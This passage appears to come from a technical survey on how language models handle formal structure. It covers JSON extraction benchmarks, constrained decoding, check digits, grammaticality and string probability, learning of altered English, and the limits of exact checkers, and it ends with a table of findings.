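*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models extract information from text, images and audio into JSON. Nearly all the models could produce valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0 percent on text, 67.2 percent on images and 23.7 percent on audio. The format is the same in all three cases, so the large differences come from how well the models understood the source. A program can't detect these errors by parsing the output.

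*LLMStructBench* (2026) tests the extraction of data from everyday emails into JSON and finds that changing the prompting strategy shifts errors between the JSON's structure and its values.

Constrained decoding shifts errors further from format to content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compares small models that are only asked for JSON with models whose decoder enforces a schema. Enforcement makes more outputs valid, but more of the remaining errors are wrong answers in the correct format. Some of this shift may come from how errors are counted, because an answer that was both malformed and wrong now counts only as wrong. Either way, retrying after a parsing failure can fix malformed JSON, but a wrong answer that parses never triggers a retry.

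**Code.** Programming languages have rules that bracket languages lack. Many, for instance, require a program to declare a variable before using it. A compiler can check such rules exactly. But generated code is usually scored by the share of programs that pass a set of unit tests, and a program can fail because of either a missing bracket or a wrong result, so the score doesn't give a separate syntax error rate to compare with the bracket experiments. As with JSON, many of the robot programs were valid but had the wrong meaning. Even with an exact checker, CodeLlama fell well short of the test cases requested.

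Some data formats use modular arithmetic in their check digits. In a 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, the digits have alternating weights of 1 and 3, and the weighted sum must be 0 modulo 10. For 9780306406157 the sum is 100. As in the digit-sum languages, every shorter prefix can be completed to a valid number, and any single wrong digit makes the number invalid. A schema that only requires 13 digits would accept the error. Checking the sum as well would catch it, but a model could still generate a number that passes and belongs to no book.

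### Grammar and probability in English

English has no exact membership test. People disagree about some sentences, and text written by people contains mistakes. Researchers therefore often use a model's probabilities to study what it has learned about grammar, but these also depend on what a sentence means. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string s as

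P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over all messages m that a writer might want to express and over g, which is 1 if the writer expresses the message grammatically and 0 otherwise.

Suppose people express message A once in a million sentences and message B once in a billion. If writers make one particular mistake in 1 percent of the sentences that express A, the resulting ungrammatical string has a probability of 10⁻⁸, ten times that of a correct sentence expressing B. But the correct sentence for A is still 99 times as likely as the mistaken one, so comparing two versions of the same message reveals the grammatical difference.

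GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. The theory predicts that the two probabilities within a matched pair will rise and fall together, that differences within pairs will correlate with human judgements, and that no single probability threshold will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported all three predictions.

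Thresholds also failed for Dyck-2, but there the experimenter knew the true probability of every string and could work out why. In English, nobody knows the probability of each message, so researchers have to control for it by comparing closely matched pairs of sentences. Critics object that people can judge a sentence without seeing a matched version of it. Under the theory, however, a string's probability combines two quantities that can't be separated using that probability alone.

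Mistakes in the training text also invalidate the bound V(q) ≥ exp(−KL(p‖q)) from the section on measurement, because it assumes that the true distribution p contains only valid strings. If 1 percent of the sentences in a corpus are ungrammatical, a model that matches the corpus perfectly has zero divergence but still writes ungrammatical sentences 1 percent of the time. The classification bound depends on the same assumption.

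### English with altered rules

Researchers have also created languages between the artificial and the natural by changing English according to a fixed rule. *Mission* (2024) trained GPT-2 models on English with, for example, shuffled or reversed word order. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (March 2026) extended the test to more languages and more alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real and the altered language equally easily, and the results did not systematically separate the two groups.

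Both studies judged the models mainly by how quickly they learned to predict text. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, measured sensitivity to grammar and text generation separately in GPT-2-style models. On BLiMP pairs, sensitivity to grammar declined only gradually as the alterations became more severe, and the decline depended on how much information nearby words still carried about a given word. But the models generated far fewer high-quality sentences at longer lengths.

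The bracket experiments show a similar gap between recognition and generation. A grammatical pair tests one contrast in a sentence someone else wrote, while generation requires the model to get every token right and continue from its own output. Compounding errors are a plausible explanation for the failures at longer lengths. Unlike a bracket string, however, a sentence can't be judged for quality by an exact rule.

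### Valid, true and worth having

Even an exact checker tests only the property someone has written into it. Formal mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof checker can decide whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem is interesting. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used a short script to produce and verify an equation that contains the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function, but whose mathematical content is 1 + 1 = 2.

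The paper extends generation in the limit to this problem. The learner can use a checker to test whether any statement belongs to the valid language F. Its target is a smaller language H of valuable statements, and its examples are a sample of H, like the existing mathematical literature. An output can therefore be false, valid but trivial, or valuable.

With the checker, the learner can cover all the valuable statements without ever writing a false one, but the checker doesn't help it separate valuable statements from trivial ones. If two candidates for H lie within the same F, the checker gives the same answers for both, so the learner can only tell them apart using the examples.

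Li, Han and colleagues also calculated how much more of H a learner can cover by writing more trivial statements. Let α be the share of valuable statements that the examples eventually include. For certain collections of languages, a learner that writes only finitely many trivial statements can guarantee covering no more than α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may write infinitely many, the best guarantee rises to 1 − α/2. With α = 0.4, these shares are 20 and 80 percent. To reach the higher share, the learner must keep writing trivial statements forever, though they can become an ever smaller fraction of its output. The theorem concerns the worst case in an idealized game, so it doesn't predict how much trivial mathematics a particular system will write.

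Most tasks don't have a checker that can verify every output directly. *Why Code, Why Now* places compilation and formal proof in the class of tasks that do. Testing a program belongs to a weaker class, because a failed test proves the program is wrong but no number of passed tests proves it right.

The value of such a partial checker depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones. If 80 percent of a model's programs are correct, about 98 percent of those that pass will be correct. If only 1 percent are correct, about 9 percent of those that pass will be. With an exact bracket checker, every accepted string is valid, however poor the model is.

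### Which findings carry over?

| Finding | Status | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models get the form right more often than the content | Tested on natural tasks | JSON from text, images and audio in *The Structured Output Benchmark* |
| Enforcing the form leaves errors of content | Tested on natural tasks | Small models in *The Constraint Tax* |
| Constrained decoding changes how often each valid output appears | Tested on natural tasks | JSON, but only with formats that allow 3 to 24 strings |
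| Sensitivity to rules and the ability to generate come apart | Tested on natural tasks | Altered English in Janarthan and colleagues |
| Training on brackets first reduces the text a model needs | Tested on natural tasks | Gains up to 7 billion parameters in Yamaguchi and colleagues, but inconsistent across seeds in Riazhskykh and colleagues |
| Nesting adds errors beyond those that come from length | Plausible but untested | Robot programs became longer as they became deeper, so their results don't separate the two |
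| Rare prefixes cause errors that a low average loss conceals | Plausible but untested | The argument applies to any training text, but the direct evidence is from artificial languages |
| Models get check digits wrong in numbers they invent | Plausible but untested | The rule has the same form as a digit sum |
| Low divergence guarantees a high validity rate | Specific to the toy setting | It requires training data without errors |
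| One program decides whether an output is fully correct | Specific to the toy setting | For JSON and code, exact checkers cover form and some other rules, but not whether the output is what the user wanted |
| Accuracy on longer numbers depends on the modulus in a predictable way | Specific to the toy setting | The prediction assumes absolute position encoding and training on a fixed maximum length |
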